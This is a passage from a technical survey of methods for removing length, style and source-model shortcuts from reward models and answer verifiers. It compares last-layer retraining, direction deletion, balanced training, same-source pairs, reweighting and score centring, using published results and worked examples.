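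In the original DFR experiments, by contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by about 9 points. They balanced the data for one known cue, negation, while Ravuru and Srivastava pooled groups for several mined patterns. The two teams also penalized the weights differently, so it's unclear why their results differ. The results do show that DFR's success with one set of groups doesn't guarantee success with another set on the same task.

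A verifier's shortcut resembles the one in CivilComments because much of the signal is in the choice of words. But judging a solution is closer to MultiNLI, since the verifier has to relate the solution to the problem and follow the steps between them. If the useful evidence depends on such relations, the CivilComments results probably overstate how well last-layer retraining would work on a verifier.

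### Deleting a direction from reward models' features

The nearest evidence from scorers themselves comes from *One Bias After Another*, which corrected five reward models without retraining them. To correct for length, the team took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and much longer rewrites of the same solutions. It averaged the final-layer features of each set and scaled the difference between the averages to length 1. Call this direction $p$. The correction replaces the features $h$ with

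$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $\alpha = 1$ deletes the direction completely. This is called null-space projection. The reward model then applies its old weights to the new features, which gives

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

The right-hand side is another final layer applied to the old features, so last-layer retraining could also have found any correction of this kind. If projection works, a suitable final layer exists, but different weights might still work even if projection fails.

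The team measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, first with the concise correct solution and then with the long rewrite. It also ran best-of-64 selection on 807 held-out questions. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the length correction:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Long correct solution | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% | 71.5% / 71.3% |
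| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% | 68.3% / 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% | 71.9% / 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% | 65.8% / 65.7% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% | 32.8% / 36.4% |

A single language model wrote all the solutions in each test, so these figures measure discrimination within a source. The four newer reward models penalized length. They were 8 to 25 points less accurate with long correct solutions than with concise ones, and the correction reduced this gap to 3 to 6 points. Their accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point, and their average best-of-64 accuracy stayed at 69.4%. Changing only the final layer therefore removed most of the dependence on length and kept the discrimination.

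DeBERTa's results show why a test of whether retraining preserves real discrimination should use cases where the shortcut doesn't help. Before the correction, DeBERTa preferred the longer text and was no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. Its accuracy with long correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because the correction removed the advantage it had gained from length, which was unrelated to correctness.

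On *RewardBench 2*, average accuracy over the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of the drop came from DeBERTa, which lost 2.2 points, and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost 1.9. The team describes the corrected reward models as no worse than the originals, but its statistical test allowed losses of up to 5 points, a generous margin for deciding whether real discrimination survives. Some of the loss could be harmless, because the benchmark compares responses from different models and a reward model can gain accuracy by preferring the right source.

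A correction that works on one dataset can have a different effect on another. On *RewardBench 2*, the length correction lowered DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalized long solutions in mathematics, so the correction shifted its rewards toward longer responses, which already received higher rewards on the benchmark. A developer who balances source models on mathematics problems should therefore check the result on other subjects.

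### Choosing what to delete

Projection can also delete useful evidence if the developer estimates the direction carelessly. In the earlier worked example, the original weights were 1.386 for source and 0.847 for quality. Subtracting the average features of all B's answers from those of all A's answers gives a direction that is mostly source but includes some quality, because A is right more often. Deleting that direction changes the source weight to $-0.12$ and lowers the quality weight to 0.49. If the developer compares only answers with the same label, the direction contains only source, and the weights become 0 and 0.847, as with balanced refitting.

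Delzer and Bender likewise recommend estimating the direction of a spurious cue in image classifiers from examples of one class, so that it doesn't also point toward the difference between classes. They add that projection preserves performance only if the useful and spurious features are close to perpendicular, which may not be true when the dataset is small or the features are highly entangled.

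Deleting all of a bias component can be worse than deleting part of it. *One Bias After Another* also examined whether reward models prefer answers labelled "high confidence" when those answers are correct. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between the preferred confidence label and correctness was 0.27. Deleting half of the confidence component raised it to 0.33, but deleting all of it lowered it to 0.10. The confidence direction evidently carried both a bias toward confident language and some real information about correctness. If a model's style correlates with whether its answers are right, deleting the whole source direction could similarly remove information the verifier needs to judge correctness.

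The losses were much larger for sycophancy, a tendency to reward responses that agree with the user. On one set of questions, the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen correctly. Deleting the agreement direction cut this rate to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct suggestion when it would otherwise have been wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. UNMASK reports a similar loss in text classification, where LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

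### Whether model style resists a linear correction

*One Bias After Another* classifies both sycophancy and sensitivity to model style as resistant to linear correction. The paper applied the correction to sycophancy and measured the damage, but its classification of style rests on an indirect test and an argument. It reports no experiment that deleted a style direction and then measured how strongly rewards still depended on resemblance to particular models.

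In the indirect test, the team trained a linear classifier to detect each bias in the final-layer features. It deleted the direction that the classifier used, then trained a second classifier on what remained. These are the AUROCs across the five reward models:

| Property | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Before deletion, style was harder to detect than length. The team takes this as evidence that one direction doesn't capture style well, but noisy style labels could also explain it, since resemblance to a model's writing is a matter of degree. After deletion, a linear classifier could recover little of either, and in three of the five reward models it recovered less of style than of length. This part of the test therefore provides no evidence that style survives a linear correction better than length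 does.

It is plausible that deleting one direction for all prompts can't work, because style intertwines with content and takes different forms on different prompts. This argument applies less strongly to refitting. For answers with the same label, the average score gap between models A and B is $w$ times the difference between their average features, as in the detection test. Refitting can bring the gap to zero by making $w$ perpendicular to that difference. If the difference points in a different direction in each subject, $w$ has to be perpendicular to all of them. With ten subjects and two labels, that makes up to 20 directions for one pair of models. A final layer with several thousand weights has enough dimensions to satisfy all these constraints, whereas deleting a single direction can't remove all the differences.

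Removing each additional direction may also remove some evidence about quality, and estimating the direction requires answers from both models in every subject. Refitting also learns only from the labels, so the developer has to balance the sources within each subject. Even if the two models' average scores are equal, the dependence may remain, because A's scores could still be more spread out than B's and so cross the cut-off at a different rate.

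The study of reward models shows that a linear change can work well for a simple property such as length, but can do damage when the unwanted signal overlaps with a useful one. It doesn't show that last-layer retraining would fail on a source shortcut, and the overlap between source and quality in a trained verifier is still unmeasured.

### Small groups and unreliable measurements

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods for image classifiers under harsher conditions than most earlier studies, with little data and very strong spurious correlations that were also present in the validation data used to choose settings. They compared DFR and Group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions to find and correct its shortcuts. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images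 to the training data and can therefore work even when a group is empty, whereas DFR needs examples from every group.

They also found that the scarcity of rare examples made choosing a method's settings unreliable. This problem would be severe for verifiers whose source models are very accurate. In the earlier case of a model with only 10 incorrect answers, DFR would choose its penalty by measuring worst-group accuracy on half of the held-out data, which leaves five of those answers. One answer then changes the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a developer who tries several penalties will tend to pick one that scored well by chance.

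The number of rare examples also limits how precisely a developer can measure whether retraining preserved discrimination. With 400 correct and 100 incorrect answers from model A and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.024, so a real loss of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the old and new layers on the same answers gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because much of the random variation is common to both.

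The comparison also needs a control, because refitting the layer on a balanced set introduces fresh examples and a new penalty as well as changing the mix of groups. A developer can separate these effects by refitting a second layer with the same procedure on an equally large set that keeps the original imbalance. If within-source AUROC falls for both layers, the small refitting set or the penalty is probably responsible. If it falls only for the balanced layer, the features useful for judging answers probably overlap with those that identify the source.

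## Corrections that change the data, the training or the scores

Refitting the final layer can't restore evidence about correctness that the features have lost. A developer can instead change the training data, the training method or the finished scores. These corrections differ in what the developer must know about the source model, how much of the network they retrain, how much they risk weakening the verifier's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and how well researchers have tested them.

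### Balancing the sources before training

Source balancing uses the same groups as DFR, but to train the whole network rather than just the last layer. Before training the scorer, the developer balances the training data so that every source model has the same share of correct answers within each subject. This requires knowing the source of every training example, while DFR requires it only for the held-out set.

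In return, balancing can change which features the network learns. In the earlier two-feature example, fitting the source cut the training signal for the content check from 0.1 to 0.064. In a balanced pool, the source doesn't predict the label, so the signal stays at 0.1 until the scorer starts to use content. Training adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the remaining error, and recognising the source no longer helps with that. Last-layer retraining can't have this effect because it starts after the features have been learned. In Kirichenko and colleagues' texture test, training the whole network on altered images worked far better than refitting the last layer.

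The source will still be easy to recognise. Balancing only removes the reward for using it.

The main drawback is that making the groups equal leaves only 400 of the 1,000 answers in the two-source pool. This matters less in DFR because the earlier layers have already trained on a full dataset, but here the network would never train on the discarded answers. The developer could keep all 1,000 and count each of A's incorrect answers and B's correct ones four times. This weighting works less well in a network large enough to memorize the answers. The gradient is proportional to $p - c$, so once the network predicts a memorized answer's label almost perfectly, multiplying its gradient by four adds almost nothing. To get 400 answers in each rare group without repetition, the developer would have to sample 2,000 answers from each model instead of 500.

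### Pairs from one source model

A developer can also train the whole scorer on same-source pairs, each made of a correct and an incorrect answer by one model to one problem. Such pairs remove both the source and difficulty cues, as they do in last-layer retraining. A verifier scores the two answers separately, but its training data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from every source. The developer needs to know that the two answers share a source but doesn't need to identify it.

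Some developers already build such pairs for other reasons. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), on a large open language model, describes making harder preference examples from several random responses by the team's best model. When a prompt had a reference answer, the team marked a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. *West-of-N* (2024) samples both responses from the language model that the reward model will later help train, so that the training pairs resemble the text the reward model will score.

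The supply of pairs depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is right with probability $a$ on every problem, $k$ independent answers include both a correct and an incorrect one with probability

$$1 - a^k - (1-a)^k$$

With four answers per problem, this is 59% for a model that is right 80% of the time but only 8% for one that is right 98% of the time. The stronger model would need 32 answers per problem to reach 48%.

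The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reads images and text, advises against making incorrect answers by inserting errors into correct ones, though this would be easier than sampling them. Citing several studies, it warns that reward models tend to learn how edited responses differ from original ones. Sampling both the correct and the incorrect answer avoids this.

The most direct evidence for same-source pairs comes from language models trained with DPO, not from scorers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six language models of about 7 billion parameters on preference pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4o gave the worst possible harmfulness rating. When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses and the model itself had written the rejected ones, the rate averaged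 54% across the models. When a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of 11 models, it averaged 22%. When the reward model picked both from the model's own responses, it averaged 14%, and this method had the lowest rate for all six models. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the choice of method changed average scores on general benchmarks by no more than about two percentage points.

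A linear classifier also separated chosen from rejected responses in the GPT-4o pairs with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial cues. However, the safest method differed from the others in two ways, because both responses came from the same source and that source was the model being trained. Models may learn better from their own outputs for reasons unrelated to superficial cues. Training on pairs in which a different model wrote both responses would separate the two explanations.

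Wang and colleagues also tried to remove individual cues from pairs whose chosen and rejected responses came from different sources. For one model, the rate of harmful responses was 51% before any cue was removed. It was 49% after matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after matching relevance to the prompt. If the difference in source caused the harmful responses, it evidently did so through more than these three cues.

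Same-source pairs don't remove every stylistic cue either. In COMMUNITY, where one model wrote every response, Verhoeven and colleagues still found formatting among the recurring differences between chosen and rejected responses. Training on same-source pairs can also leave a reward model's inherited preference for a source unchanged, because both responses get the same bonus and it cancels in the loss.

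### Reusing responses across prompts

A developer with no source records might hope to weaken all stylistic cues at once. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, attempt this by reusing responses across prompts. They distinguish a response's fit to its prompt from "context-free artifacts", such as length or a stock phrase, that are the same whatever the prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, take its chosen and rejected responses, and add the chosen and rejected responses from two other, randomly selected prompts. The six responses make 15 pairs.
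2. Keep the original label for the original pair. In the eight pairs that match an on-topic response with an off-topic one, mark the on-topic response as chosen, even if it was originally rejected.
3. Label the six pairs of two off-topic responses as ties.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, keep those where its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label, and train a new reward model on these and the original pairs.

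The method expanded 700,000 preference pairs into 2.4 million training examples. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on difficult chat comparisons, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team suggests that context-free artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. The drop is a concern for verifiers because they mostly judge answers in those areas.

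The main experiments tested length and a planted phrase, but not source identity. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen training responses. In best-of-N selection, the new reward model favoured responses with this phrase less than an ordinary reward model did.

Suppose source model A wrote every chosen response and source model B every rejected one. Nine of the 15 pairs then compare A with B. A wins three, B wins two and four are ties, so the source alone no longer determines the label. But a reward model could still fit all 15 labels by learning to prefer an on-topic response to an off-topic one, to prefer A when both are on topic, and to call a tie when neither is. The paper's proof that the augmentation removes context-free artifacts doesn't exclude this rule, because the rule also depends on the prompt. At test time the responses are usually all on topic, so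 a reward model that had learned this rule would again choose by source.

### Reweighting examples that depend on style

DynaCF, Liu and colleagues' method and the source of the earlier figures on easy and hard comparisons, gives less weight to existing training pairs if the reward model's preference seems to depend on style. It adds no new pairs. Before training, the team uses simple rules to make edited versions of each chosen response, changing features such as formatting, verbosity, tone and stock phrases while keeping the meaning. In mathematics and code, the edits must preserve elements such as numbers.

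During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions. Let $m$ be the original margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$. With $K$ edits, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad \text{weight} = \max(0.1,\ 1 - S)$$

The second term adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, for edits after which the rejected response scores higher. If the only edit lowers the margin from 0.9 to 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much in the Bradley-Terry loss.

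With DynaCF, accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on easy comparisons barely changed. The smaller model's 50.0% is what guessing would give, so DynaCF cancelled a harmful preference for style without making the model good at these comparisons. When the team computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, which is worse than with no correction.

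DynaCF's edits targeted presentation rather than source identity. The obvious extension would be to rewrite the winning response in the other model's style. If the reward model favours A, this lowers the score of A's winning responses and raises the score of B's by a similar amount. The formula uses the absolute change, so both kinds of pair lose weight, even though the pairs B wins are evidence against the shortcut. Counting only edits that lower the margin would avoid this. Neither version can help much if A wins every pair, because reweighting can't supply examples in which B wins.

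Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, also target style in general, but they weight each training pair by its estimated effect on benchmark losses. They report a gain of 14.2 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons with overall accuracy preserved. Accuracy fell on a subset of safety questions, a drop they traced to a small class of training pairs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, create training pairs by exaggerating an unwanted feature of a response, such as vagueness or jargon, and marking the exaggerated version as rejected. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered reward models' rate of disagreement with the majority of human judges from 39.4% to 32.5% while maintaining performance on RewardBench. If this method were applied to source models, always rejecting the version in A's style would train the scorer to penalize A, so the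 developer would need equal numbers of edits in both directions.

### Penalising listed cues

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) change the training loss in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their method, PRISM, is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name. The developer first lists the cues to suppress and measures each one as a number $\phi_j(y)$ for every response. Ye and colleagues computed length and vocabulary variety directly, and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness.

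For each pair, a kernel measures how similar the two responses are on these cues:

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\phi_j(y_c) - \phi_j(y_r))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, so $K$ is 1 when the responses match on every cue and close to 0 when they differ widely. The widths $\omega_j$ determine how quickly it falls. The loss is then

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s_c - s_r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(s, \phi_j)^2$$

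Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ trains the reward model toward a larger margin when the listed cues can't distinguish the responses. The second term penalizes any correlation between rewards and cues within a training batch. Ye and colleagues kept both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at or below 0.1, so the kernel can increase the gradient from a pair only slightly, by at most about 10%.

Their 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same base model. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but its accuracy on the hard comparisons was 46.9%, which is below chance. Removing the correlation with those three cues evidently left other misleading cues in place. The main tests didn't include source identity.

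The method could treat the source as another cue, either recorded or estimated by a classifier. But the correlation penalty doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a real difference in quality. In the two-source pool, even a perfect verifier's verdicts would have a correlation of 0.6 with the source, because A is right more often, and the loss would penalize the verifier for it. The developer should therefore calculate the correlation separately among correct and incorrect answers, or use balanced batches. Ye and colleagues' list includes helpfulness, which raises the same concern because a reward model should presumably detect it.

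### Subtracting each source's average score

The simplest correction adjusts the scores without changing the network. The developer calculates the average score for each source model's answers and subtracts it from the score of each of those answers. For the scorer that gives all of A's answers 0.8 and all of B's 0.2, every corrected score is zero. This removes both the preference for A and the appearance that the scorer can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

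This procedure, called score centring here, works less well when the scorer also judges content. In the worked example for last-layer retraining, the verifier had a source weight of 1.386 and a quality weight of 0.847. Its raw scores average 1.589 for A and −1.589 for B. The source bonus accounts for 1.386 of the size of each average. Centring removes that bonus, but it also removes the remaining 0.203, which is there because A's answers really do look sound more often.

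A sound-looking answer then scores 1.05 if it comes from B and 0.64 if it comes from A. In the original pool, however, 37% of sound-looking answers from B are correct, compared with 90% of those from A.

A more careful version uses graded answers. For each source, the developer averages the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately, then subtracts the midpoint of the two averages from that source's scores. For A, the averages are 1.725 and 1.047, so the midpoint is 1.386, exactly the source bonus.

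| Measure | Original scores | Centred on the plain average | Centred on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original mix | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.864 | 0.574 | 0.70 |
| Within-source AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Centring on the plain average does as much damage to a verifier that never had the shortcut, lowering the pooled AUROC of one that uses only the quality feature from 0.70 to 0.574. The midpoint version leaves that verifier unchanged and gives the same result here as refitting the final layer. It also needs few examples, because it estimates one number per source instead of thousands of weights. With only ten incorrect answers from A, the error in the midpoint from those answers would typically be about 0.12, which is small compared with a bonus of 1.386.

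Corrections for length carry a similar risk of subtracting too much. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used reward models to label preference data and then trained language models on the labels. Two existing length corrections tended to make the resulting language models worse, perhaps because the corrections penalized long responses more than necessary.

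Whichever average the developer uses, centring requires knowing the source of every answer at test time, and it has no average to subtract for a model the developer has never graded. It also can't change how a scorer ranks one model's answers. If style distorts that ranking, as in the earlier example, a balanced final layer can help. In reinforcement learning, centring shifts every reward equally, so the model can still gain by imitating A.

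### Matching the correction to the case

The table compares these corrections with last-layer retraining.

| Correction | What the developer must know | What it retrains | What it can lose | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Source of each held-out answer | Final layer | Evidence that overlaps with the source | Shortcuts in image and text classifiers |
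| Source balancing | Source of each training answer | Whole network | Discarded training answers | Balanced training of image classifiers |
| Same-source pairs | Which answers share a source | Whole network | Problems a model always or never solves | Source of pairs, in language models trained with DPO |
| RRM | Nothing | Whole network | Accuracy on reasoning | Length and a planted phrase |
| DynaCF | How to edit a cue without changing the meaning | Whole network | Weight on informative pairs | Formatting, verbosity, tone and templates |
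| Invariant kernel | A measurement of each cue | Whole network | Quality that correlates with a cue | Length, tone and sycophancy |
| Score centring | Source of every scored answer | Nothing | Real differences between models | Supported here by the worked example |

When an existing scorer's features must stay frozen, subtracting the midpoint takes the least work if the source is known at test time and the scorer only has to compare answers from different models. Refitting the final layer on balanced answers is better if the source is unknown, because the new layer needs no source label after training, or if style distorts the ranking of one model's answers.

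Other methods also edit a finished reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) finds internal features that respond to style and suppresses them when the model scores a response. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the final layer to reduce how much it depends on attributes such as length and confidence, with average gains of 6.9 to 18.0 points on three benchmarks. Both methods target superficial attributes of the response, so a developer would still have to test whether they correct for source identity.

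If the developer can retrain the scorer, same-source pairs from several models are the best starting point. They expose the scorer to different models' mistakes and need no source label at test time. For a reward model, the developer should add some balanced pairs with different sources, because same-source pairs don't remove an inherited bonus. The developer can then use RRM, DynaCF or the invariant kernel to address other cues, as long as they check that accuracy on reasoning doesn't fall.

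If the source is known at test time, the developer can still add each model's track record separately. Otherwise, the scorer has to work on responses from models that were not in its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out some response models from training to test this.
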